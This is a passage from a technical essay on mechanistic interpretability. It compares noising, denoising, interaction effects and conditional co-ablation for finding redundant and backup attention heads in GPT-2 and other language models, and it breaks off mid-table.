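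A speed test put up to dozens of copies of the story of the two rock throwers into one model, and the method had to name the responsible thrower in each copy. Exact enumeration ran out of time at 17 variables, where it would have had to try 65,025 combinations. Within an hour, sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings. It named the right thrower more than 85% of the time up to at least 73 variables. In a direct comparison, accuracy averaged 94% with witnesses and 86% without. The test is fairly easy, because guessing would score 50% and the copies hardly interact. Even 145 variables is only slightly more than the number of attention heads in pythia-1b.

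None of their tests treats a neuron, an attention head or a layer as a candidate cause. The closest test uses a commercial model that estimates house prices, which has machine-learned parts and was trained on millions of records. The method scored this model's internal variables, whose names are confidential, and there is no independent answer to check the scores against. Neural networks would still suit the method in one respect, because its most demanding requirement is a causal model that we can trust, and a network already is one. Each draw would require two forward passes with several patches in each.

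### Backgrounds that never occurred

A critic could object that the averaged score measures what would happen in situations that never arose, when we wanted to know what was responsible for this output.

I think the objection succeeds against the plain dependence score. Suppose A1 = 1 in two runs of the redundant network. In one run A2 is also 1, so the output would have survived without A1. In the other A2 is 0, so A1 produced the output alone. A1 played a different part in each run, but its dependence is 1/2 in both because the calculation averages over A2 instead of using its actual value. A score that is the same whatever the rest of the network did can't be a score for one run. Similarly, in the bank example, Bob, a man with bad credit, failed the credit check and was refused a loan. The average effect of gender on loans is 0.383 whether we are explaining his rejection or Alice's.

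This objection applies less to scores that freeze witnesses, since the frozen values come from the run. With an even chance of freezing, A1's dependence is 1/4 in the run where A2 was on and 3/4 in the run where it was off. Likewise, the causal impact of gender is 0.263 for Alice and 0.019 for Bob. But causal impact is still partly general. The 9% for changing Alice's credit alone comes entirely from the possibility that the bank did check her, and would be 0 if we knew that it hadn't.

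One reply is that explanations always depend on what the audience doesn't know. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) models a listener who assigns a probability to each situation consistent with what he knows. In its example, Bob sees that Alice has a tan, which could have come from a sunny trip to Rome, a tanning salon, or both. That leaves five possible combinations of "in Rome", "sunny there" and "went to a salon". "Because I was in Rome" is a good explanation partly because it lets Bob infer other things, such as that the weather was fine. It would be a bad explanation if he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week. On this account, situations that never occurred belong in an explanation as long as the listener can't rule them out.

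This argument for averaging is stronger for a loan applicant or a crash investigator than for someone studying a neural network. A researcher can read every activation in the run, so only one background is consistent with what she knows. By averaging over others, she learns nothing more about how this output came about, but she does learn what the component is likely to do on the next input. She needs to know this to claim that a head belongs to a circuit for subject-verb agreement, or to predict the effect of removing it.

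## Redundancy: components that are each sufficient

In the redundant network, single ablation gives A1 and A2 a score of 0 each, although they are the only components that feed the output. How often this misleads researchers depends on how common such pairs are in trained networks, and in 2024 Mueller had only indirect evidence that they exist. Engineers can remove many parts of a trained network, or train a much smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance. This doesn't establish redundancy, because the removable parts may do nothing. But *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a null result from ablation doesn't show that a part is idle either.

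Redundancy is a matter of degree, and exact redundancy is the extreme case. Suppose the output levels off gradually instead of being capped, with y = x − x²/4 and x = A1 + A2. When both components are active (A1 = A2 = 1), y = 1, and when only one is active, y = 3/4. Ablating either one therefore lowers the output by only 1/4, even though either alone can produce three-quarters of it. The components are only partly redundant, but a researcher who discards every component that scores below 0.3 will still discard both.

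### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such arrangements in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They sorted its connections by how the inputs to a receiving component B combine:

- In an AND gate, B is active only if all its inputs are.
- In an OR gate, B is active if at least one input is.
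- In an ADDER gate, B is the sum of its inputs.

They illustrate the gates with a one-layer toy transformer. Its AND and OR gates are the same as the conjunctive and redundant networks above. In its ADDER gate, A1 contributes 1 and A2 contributes 1.5.

| Gate | Normal output | Noising effect of A1 | Denoising effect of A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

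Noising misses the OR gate because A2 still has its clean value and keeps B active. Denoising misses the AND gate because A2 still has its corrupted value and keeps B inactive. In the ADDER gate, A1 adds 1 regardless of A2's value, so both tests find it. Heimersheim and Nanda had already described the AND and OR cases. To tell the gates apart, Chen and colleagues build one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Connections only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, those only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and those in both belong to ADDER gates.

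Most automated searches use noising alone, and which inputs of an OR gate they keep depends on how they search. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. It removes one input of an OR gate without harm, but the other then becomes necessary, so it keeps that one. Which input it keeps therefore depends on the order of the search. EdgePruning learns a mask over all connections at once. It also keeps one input, because adding another would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. EAP uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the others in place, so it keeps neither input.

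The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. So a search that rewards faithfulness and small size will leave out redundant components even when it works perfectly.

### What the combined method found

Chen and colleagues tested all three search methods on three tasks. In the indirect-object task, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should name "Mary" as the recipient. In the greater-than task, the model should give a later year as the end of a war that began in 1517. In the agreement task, it should continue "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" rather than "herself".

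The combined method improved completeness. In comparisons at six sizes, from 100 to 5000 connections, removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The gap was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates altogether. Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and EdgePruning but rose clearly for EAP. Circuits built by denoising alone were less faithful, as we would expect if they lack parts of the AND gates.

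The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Among 1000-connection circuits for the indirect-object task, two noising circuits from EdgePruning differed on average by about 90 more connections than two combined circuits did. The figure was 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This fits the idea that noising selects arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. For EdgePruning, though, the combined mask is the average of two separately learned masks, and averaging would reduce random variation even in a network without OR gates.

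The proportions of the gates are weak evidence about GPT-2. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, EAP found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning found few of either AND or OR. Chen and colleagues attribute these differences to the search methods. They also chose noising and denoising circuits of roughly equal size, because misclassification was lowest at that setting. If two circuits are exactly equal in size, noising and denoising must each find the same number of connections that the other misses, so the method partly determines the balance between AND and OR.

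Their evidence that the OR gates are real comes from removing one or two connections into the same receiver. For OR gates, removing one barely changed the model's predictions. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The connections into an OR gate also came almost entirely from components with the same function, while AND gates combined different functions.

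This is good evidence of strong overlap, but it does not establish strict redundancy. Chen and colleagues treat a sufficiently small effect as no effect, so the label depends on a threshold. In the example where the output levels off gradually, A1 has a noising effect of 1/4 and a denoising effect of 3/4. It would be labeled part of an OR gate with a threshold of 1/2, but part of an ADDER gate with a threshold of 1/5. The OR label also covers preemption, because A1 has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1 in both the preempting network and the redundant one.

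### Noising as the sum of two effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a more general account that needs no gates or thresholds. It uses four runs: the clean run, the corrupted run, and the two patched runs that mix them. Written out, the interaction effect (the noising effect minus the denoising effect) is

Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, clean value) − Y(clean, corrupted value) + Y(corrupted).

Rearranging the definition gives

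noising effect = denoising effect + interaction effect.

They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because all paths that bypass the component keep their corrupted values. The interaction effect measures how much the component's influence changes when those paths have clean values instead.

| Network and component | Denoising effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
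| Redundant: A1 or A2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradual levelling off: A1 or A2 | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| Preempting: A1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Preempting: A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunctive: A1 or A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the redundant network, single ablation gives A1 a score of 0 because its full effect (1) and the interaction (−1) cancel out. A2 in the preempting network also scores 0, but because it has no effect or interaction to cancel.

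Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove what makes the interaction large. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the clean and corrupted runs, and δ_B the change in its bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output score, and H̄ the average of its matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, over the region between the four runs. Then

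interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, and |interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

In the example of gradual levelling off, both changes are 1 and the second derivative of x − x²/4 is −1/2, so the interaction is −1/2, as in the table. The formula assumes a smooth function, so it doesn't apply to the cap in the redundant network, which has a sharp corner. But there too, the interaction exists only because the response is nonlinear.

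The interaction is therefore zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unaffected. It is also zero if their effects on the output add up, for example because everything downstream is linear. Components can be redundant only if the response levels off somewhere between them and the output.

### How large the interactions are

The formula explains why noising and denoising rankings correlated at 0.996 for agreement prompts, which differ by only one word. The small interactions also suggest that redundancy among heads is rare on these prompts. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names but 0.509 when it replaced all the names. It was 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

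Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, because they then know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below 10⁻⁵ for every component and input. The compiler gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add up. A method can therefore score perfectly on these programs and still miss overlapping components in a real language model.

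The next table shows results for four heads of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, with all names replaced. The values are changes in the logit difference, averaged over 1000 prompt pairs, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Denoising effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
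| Layer 9, head 6 | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

Both heads in layer 9 copy the right name to the output. One head's measured effect is about a ninth as large under noising as under denoising, and the other head appears harmful under noising. We can't tell from either result which other components are involved, because the interaction is with the rest of the model as a whole.

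Ranking heads by denoising alone would remove the interaction, but it would also miss heads that noising finds. Head 6 in layer 8 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them is by denoising. These heads have nothing to detect when the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, and restoring one of them doesn't restore the others it works with. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right.

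### Interactions within a set

When researchers ablate several components together, the effects of the set include further interactions among its members. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

effect of ablating a set = sum of the single noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions of every subset with two or more members.

The cross-interaction of a pair of components is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 in the redundant network and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the conjunctive network. These signs are the opposite of those for single components. A cross-interaction is positive if ablating one component makes the other more important, as happens when the two overlap.

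Two MLP layers in GPT-2 small overlap on the greater-than task. Ablating layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Ablating each layer separately identifies both but understates their combined effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a larger gap for eleven heads, including backups, in the indirect-object circuit. Ablating them together lowered the score by 1.30, compared with 0.67 for the sum of their individual effects. For a random set of heads of the same size, the effects were roughly additive.

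Negative cross-interactions can be just as large. Researchers had found a circuit of 26 heads that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Ablating these heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating only the circuit had the larger effect on 860 of the 1000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then favoured the wrong name. The cross-interaction is therefore −2.52.

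A single score for each pair of heads can also hide mixed behavior, because two heads may overlap on some prompts and depend on each other on others. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore scores redundancy and synergy separately for ten heads of the same circuit. Two groups that both help detect the repeated name scored 0.226 for redundancy and 0 for synergy. One of these groups, paired with the heads that use its signal, scored 0.003 for redundancy and 0.383 for synergy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise paired heads that help detect the repetition with heads that use the result, and found negative cross-interactions in all 36 pairs.

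Some studies interpret the signs the other way round. Ablating redundant components does little damage separately and a lot together, so the joint damage exceeds the sum. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines a transformer that classifies sprays of particles, instead treats joint damage below the sum as redundancy. Ablating its most "redundant" pair of heads together does 0.73 of damage, while the separate ablations add up to 2.24. At least one of the two heads must therefore account for 1.12 or more when ablated alone, so losing both does less damage than losing that one. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) also infers redundancy from a joint effect 24% below the sum in a medical language model, AlphaMed-8B, though it cautions that this is a single measurement. The reasoning would be right for denoising, since restoring two redundant components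 together recovers no more than restoring either alone.

### Sets that can replace each other

Studies of larger models and larger sets come closer to answering Mueller's question. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) looked for the smallest group of heads whose joint ablation destroys a model's ability to copy earlier text. The group had one or two heads in small models and early in training, and three in large models late in training. At the end of training, no single head passed the study's threshold in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. If three is the minimum, the model keeps the ability when any two of those heads are removed, so the third is sufficient together with the rest of the model. This is probably the closest result to strict redundancy in these experiments. It doesn't show that all three heads contribute in an ordinary run, because one could be a backup that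 takes over when the others are removed.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads often substitute for one another in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They learned a gate between 0 and 1 for each head, with a slight pressure to close it, and repeated the procedure with ten random seeds. A gate that stays open despite the pressure indicates that its head supports the task. On syntax questions, 0.7% to 1.5% of heads supported the task in every run, while 68% to 73% did so in at least one. On mathematics, 18% to 38% did so in every run. Whether a head is needed seems to depend on which others the procedure has already closed, much as ACDC's choice within an OR gate depends on the order of its search. But the sufficient units here are large sets of heads, and the results don't show that any single head is sufficient.

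Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two circuits in GPT-2 that each chose the right indirect object every time when all other connections were set to zero. The circuits had 1158 and 1289 connections and shared 96. Removing either circuit from the intact model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. If the circuits were redundant there, the remaining one should still have done the task. The test is slightly unfair because removing one circuit also removes the 96 shared connections that the other needs. Still, the results show only that each circuit is sufficient in isolation.

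A component's sufficiency in isolation can be a poor guide to what it normally does. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also describes a chain of three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy by itself. The chain runs through head 7 in layer 10. This appears to be the same head that Vaidyanathan and colleagues rank last of all 144 by both noising and denoising, because it pushes the intact model towards the wrong name.

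Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Ablating one connection at a time therefore misses all three, although the model needs at least two of them to stay accurate. It is unclear why two are enough, since removing any one connection should already break the chain.

Redundancy also depends on what counts as a component. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a unit that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating it hardly changed the model's predictions, because many other units carried the same distinction. The paper recommends ablating the feature's direction, which removes the distinction from every unit at once. If we treat that direction as the component, instead of the redundant units, there is a single cause that ordinary ablation can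 find.

### How the three views assign credit

The two MLP layers in the greater-than task show how the views differ when components overlap. Counterfactual dependence assigns them scores of 0.374 and 0.517, leaving 0.216 of the joint effect unassigned. These scores correctly predict the effect of removing one layer, but they are too low to describe each layer's role in producing the output.

Shapley values give graded scores of 0.482 for layer 1 and 0.625 for layer 2, which sum to the joint effect. But they don't show how much each component's effect depends on whether the others are intact. Layer 1's effect is 0.374 with layer 2 intact and 0.590 with it ablated, and the difference was much larger for the heads in layer 9. Reporting the noising effect, the denoising effect and their difference preserves this information and takes little extra work.

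To apply Halpern and Pearl's definition, we have to decide how large a drop counts as losing the output. Suppose we hold nothing else fixed and treat the average effects as if they came from one prompt.

| Drop that counts as losing the output | Actual causes | Responsibility of layer 1 | Responsibility of layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.3 | Each layer by itself | 1 | 1 |
| More than 0.45 | Layer 2 | 0 | 1 |
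| More than 0.8 | Both layers together | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Layer 1's degree of responsibility goes from 1 to 0 and back up to 1/2 as the threshold rises, although the network stays the same. For continuous effects like these, the graded score seems more useful.

### The cost of searching over sets

Testing only pairs of components misses redundancy among three. If three components are each sufficient, ablating any one or two of them changes nothing, and the only nonzero term in the decomposition is the three-way interaction. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and each set needs its own run on every prompt. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have more than 67 million interaction terms.

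A strictly redundant component has no noising effect but a full denoising effect, so researchers can shortlist components by denoising and then ablate the shortlisted ones together. This only doubles the number of single-component runs. This method fails when the redundant units are themselves combinations of components. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both active or if C and D are both active, and all four are active in the clean run. Ablating any one leaves the other pair intact, and restoring any one in a corrupted run completes neither pair. All four components then look inert, with a noising effect, a denoising effect and an interaction effect of 0.

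The gate method of Chen, Yang and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. Real models may well contain such arrangements, because the sufficient sets that Nam and colleagues found have many members. The other two views would detect these arrangements. Each of the four components belongs to a minimal joint cause of two, such as A and C, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. If we switch the other three on or off independently with equal probability, the output depends on A in 3/8 of the backgrounds. But both calculations require runs with several components changed at once.

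Grouping components first would make the search smaller, since five groups of heads have only 31 possible combinations. The groups in the indirect-object circuit came from detailed manual work. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest automatically finding groups that share a function, but the components used in other tasks may not form such clear groups.

Another approach is to search for the combinations most likely to change the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small parts and marks some as important for each input. It requires the output to stay the same for every subset that contains the important parts, which is the strictest form of the robustness view's idea of sufficiency. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method samples some at random and uses gradients to find others that change the output as much as possible. Even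 a perfect search could miss redundancy, because marking only A1 as important in the redundant network would meet the requirement.

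## Preemption: backup components in language models

In the preempting network, A2 is inactive during the run but would have supplied the whole output if A1 had failed. It is hard to say whether A2 shares responsibility for the output. Urbaniak and colleagues describe preemption as a case in which something prevents the backup from operating. A component that is idle for an unrelated reason is therefore not a preempted backup, and neither is one that was working all along.

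### History: how researchers found backups, 2022 to 2024

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small performs the indirect-object task of finishing prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, with an average difference of 3.56.

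Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. For each attention head, they patched in its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only along paths that avoid other heads. Heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 had large positive effects. These heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and steer the name movers away from it.

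To check that they hadn't missed any copies, they then mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, other heads were now writing "Mary" to the output. They selected the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like the original name movers, and the other four attend to the names in different ways.

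Two of the eight heads, 0 and 7 in layer 9, can't be backups in the same sense as A2. They run in parallel with two of the name movers and before the third, so ablating the name movers can't change their output. At most, the rescaling step before the logits gives that output more weight. The other six run after at least two of the name movers, so their output can change when those name movers are ablated.

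Wang and colleagues guessed that backups arise from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components even without dropout, which would favour networks that can compensate.

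"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) found evidence of backup in a gap between direct and total effects. The experiment ablated one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. We would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than before. The paper named this effect after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

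At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, later components made up for about 70% of the loss. Some of this recovery came from MLP layers that normally push down the model's top prediction and did so less after the ablation. By layer 23 of 32, these MLP layers accounted for almost all of the response.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a small function, y = x + f, where x normally equals an input u. The backup f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise, so setting x to 0 leaves y at u. This is almost the same as the preempting network, with A1 as x and A2 as f, except that A2 supplies only the missing amount, whereas f supplies all of u whenever x differs from u at all.

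Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

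In many models, ablating a head in the later layers led to some repair, but the repair was partial and noisy. Repair for the same head was far smaller than the head's direct effect on some tokens and far larger on others, so ablation sometimes improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms behind this repair.

One is LayerNorm, the rescaling step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then

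change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication.

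The other mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for ablating one head made up for at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt.

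Neither mechanism is preemption, because rescaling involves no standby component and an erasing neuron is already active in the intact run. A total effect well below the direct effect therefore does not by itself show that a model has backups.

Rushing and Nanda's explanation of the name movers resembles preemption. They suggest that an earlier part of the model signals that a name needs copying, and that the first head able to copy it does so and then signals that the name has been copied. Later heads that can also copy names would do so only if the first one failed. As evidence, they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names on other kinds of text, so the term "backup" fits their role in this task better than it fits the heads in general.

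### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking for heads that write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents a more general method that doesn't require knowing the correct answer or what a backup should do. A researcher supplies a primary set S, such as the three name movers, and scores every other component u as follows.

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
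2. Ablate S and take the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Ablate u as well and record the further change, δ(u | S).
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

score(u) = E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u))

Here E is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts. Each token is weighted by its probability in the intact model. A change that raises every logit equally has a variance of 0, as it should, because it leaves the softmax probabilities the same. With 141 candidate heads, the method takes 283 runs on each prompt, plus the clean run.

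The small networks have only one output, so we use the squared change in that output as E. In the preempting network, we take S to be A1. Ablating A2 in the intact network changes nothing, because A2 is already 0. After we ablate A1, A2 rises to 1 and keeps y at 1, and ablating A2 as well lowers y to 0. A2's score is therefore 1² − 0² = 1, while an irrelevant component scores 0.

| Network | Primary | Candidate | Effect with primary present | Effect with primary removed | Score |
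|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preempting | A1 | A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Preempting | A2 | A1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | A1 | A2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunctive | A1 | A2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The second row shows that exchanging A1 and A2 makes no difference. A high score means that one component can make up for the loss of the other, but it doesn't show which of them produced the output. The researcher has already decided which one did by choosing S. The score is also the same in the redundant network, so it can't distinguish preemption from redundancy. To tell them apart, we have to look at the intact run, where A2 is active in the redundant network and inactive in the preempting one.

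### What the intact model can't reveal

The paper also proves that certain scores can't distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof uses a network with one gate, which we can write as

y = q + (1 − q) × b.

Here q is 1 while the primary works and 0 once it is ablated, and b is the backup. Another component, n, is not connected to the output. Both b and n have an activation of 1. While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is 0, so ablating b or n does not change the output, and the output's slope with respect to each is 0. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, slope and ablation effect in the intact model is therefore the same for b and n. Once the primary is ablated, y = b, so ablating b removes the output, while ablating n still has no effect.

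This proves only that such scores can fail. In the preempting network, y = A1 + A2, so the output's slope with respect to A2 is 1. An irrelevant component has a slope of 0, so the slope distinguishes the two. Attribution patching, a common way to estimate ablation effects from gradients, loses this distinction because it multiplies the slope by the activation. A2's activation is 0, so its score is 0, the same as an irrelevant component's.

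The proof also applies only to scores that treat each component separately. It doesn't rule out comparing a head's activity with that of the name movers, or looking at which words the head attends to.

### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

The main experiment supplied the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads, with the eight documented backups as the right answers. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. (The loss is proportionally larger than the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported, but they used mean ablation and other prompts.)

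The next table gives each ranking's ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Measured in | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP*, a refined form of attribution patching | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | Damaged model | 0.758 |
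| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers' | Intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact model | 0.96 |

Conditional co-ablation did far better than the intact-model scores that the proof covers. The comparison between the two states seems to matter more than how the score measures an effect, since taking the same difference with AtP* gave 0.938. But the intact model does contain enough information to find these backups, as the last two rows show. Measuring attention to the right name requires knowing the task, whereas measuring similarity of activity requires knowing only which heads are the name movers, which conditional co-ablation also requires.

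A ranking with an AUC of 0.941 can also have many errors near the top, because only 8 of the 141 heads are documented backups. The top eight heads included four of these backups, and the top 20 included six.

The test could favour the new method, because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. The researchers therefore built a second set of right answers from the intact model alone. They found five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the output, three of them among the documented eight. On this set, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444. Single ablation was almost bound to do badly, since the heads were selected for their small contributions, but the result shows that the new method's success does not depend on using answers found by removing the name movers.

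The high scores depend on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the ablation disturbs the model. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the logits. With these as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40.

They then tested whether the identified heads help the model recover after ablation. With the name movers ablated, they froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that these heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. The further drop was 0.57 when they froze the documented backups, and it averaged 0.27, with a wide spread, when they froze eight random heads. However, freezing the top eight heads from AtP* produced a drop of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup. Freezing a head that normally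 reduces the logit difference also limits recovery, because the head keeps reducing it as much as in the intact run. So a large drop shows that a set of heads helps the model recover, but not that they took over the name movers' function.

The next experiment tested whether the circuit was complete. Removing the name movers should lower the logit difference as much in a complete circuit as in the full model. Without the backups in the circuit, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24, smaller than the published circuit's 0.30. Adding the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced it to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether a method has found the right heads.

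The evidence that the recovered heads have the same role as the documented backups is weaker. The researchers removed each set together with the name movers and compared the resulting logit differences prompt by prompt. The gap averaged 0.99, more than a third of the original logit difference of 2.57. Between random sets and the documented backups, the gap was 1.24, which is not much worse. The recovered heads did better when the comparison used the probabilities of all possible next words.

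The direct contributions of each group of heads to the logit difference show how the work was redistributed.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The heads not labeled as backups compensated for as much of the loss as the eight backups did. Two heads that normally lower the model's score for the correct name probably account for part of this. Wang and colleagues found that both lowered the score less after the knockout, and that one of them, head 7 in layer 10, began to raise it.

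### Other mechanisms and models

Documented backups exist only for this circuit, so elsewhere the researchers had to measure repair directly. In GPT-2 small, they ablated four kinds of head separately, each on three types of prompt, and recorded how much the model lost when they then froze each remaining head. Heads with higher conditional scores tended to contribute more to the repair in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

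They also tested eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Pythia, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The primary set in each model was its four strongest induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. Removing these heads together with the ten highest-scoring heads did more damage in every model than removing them with ten random heads, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

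This is weak evidence for backups, because removing ten generally important heads would also do more damage than removing ten random ones. AtP*, which uses only the intact model, did about as well, with an average ratio of 6.86 against 6.70 for conditional co-ablation. Rushing and Nanda had also observed informally that models don't seem to repair the loss of induction heads.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports a test for backup circuits in four models. The researchers deleted the circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things, then repeated the search that had found them on what remained of each model. They found no compact replacement in any model, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

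Backups do occur in larger models on the indirect-object task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated retrieval heads, which copy the right name as the name movers do, in GPT-2 XL and in six Pythia models. They divided the repair exactly into three parts:

loss at the output = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − rescaling.

Released suppression comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, but lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from the backup response and 0.32 from released suppression.

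Gupta and colleagues measured the backups' effect by fixing the outputs of the most responsive heads at their clean values. The table gives the loss in logit difference for the smallest Pythia model, a mid-sized one and the largest. A negative loss means the logit difference in favor of the right name grew after the ablation.

| Model | Contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backups frozen | Loss, backups and suppressors frozen |
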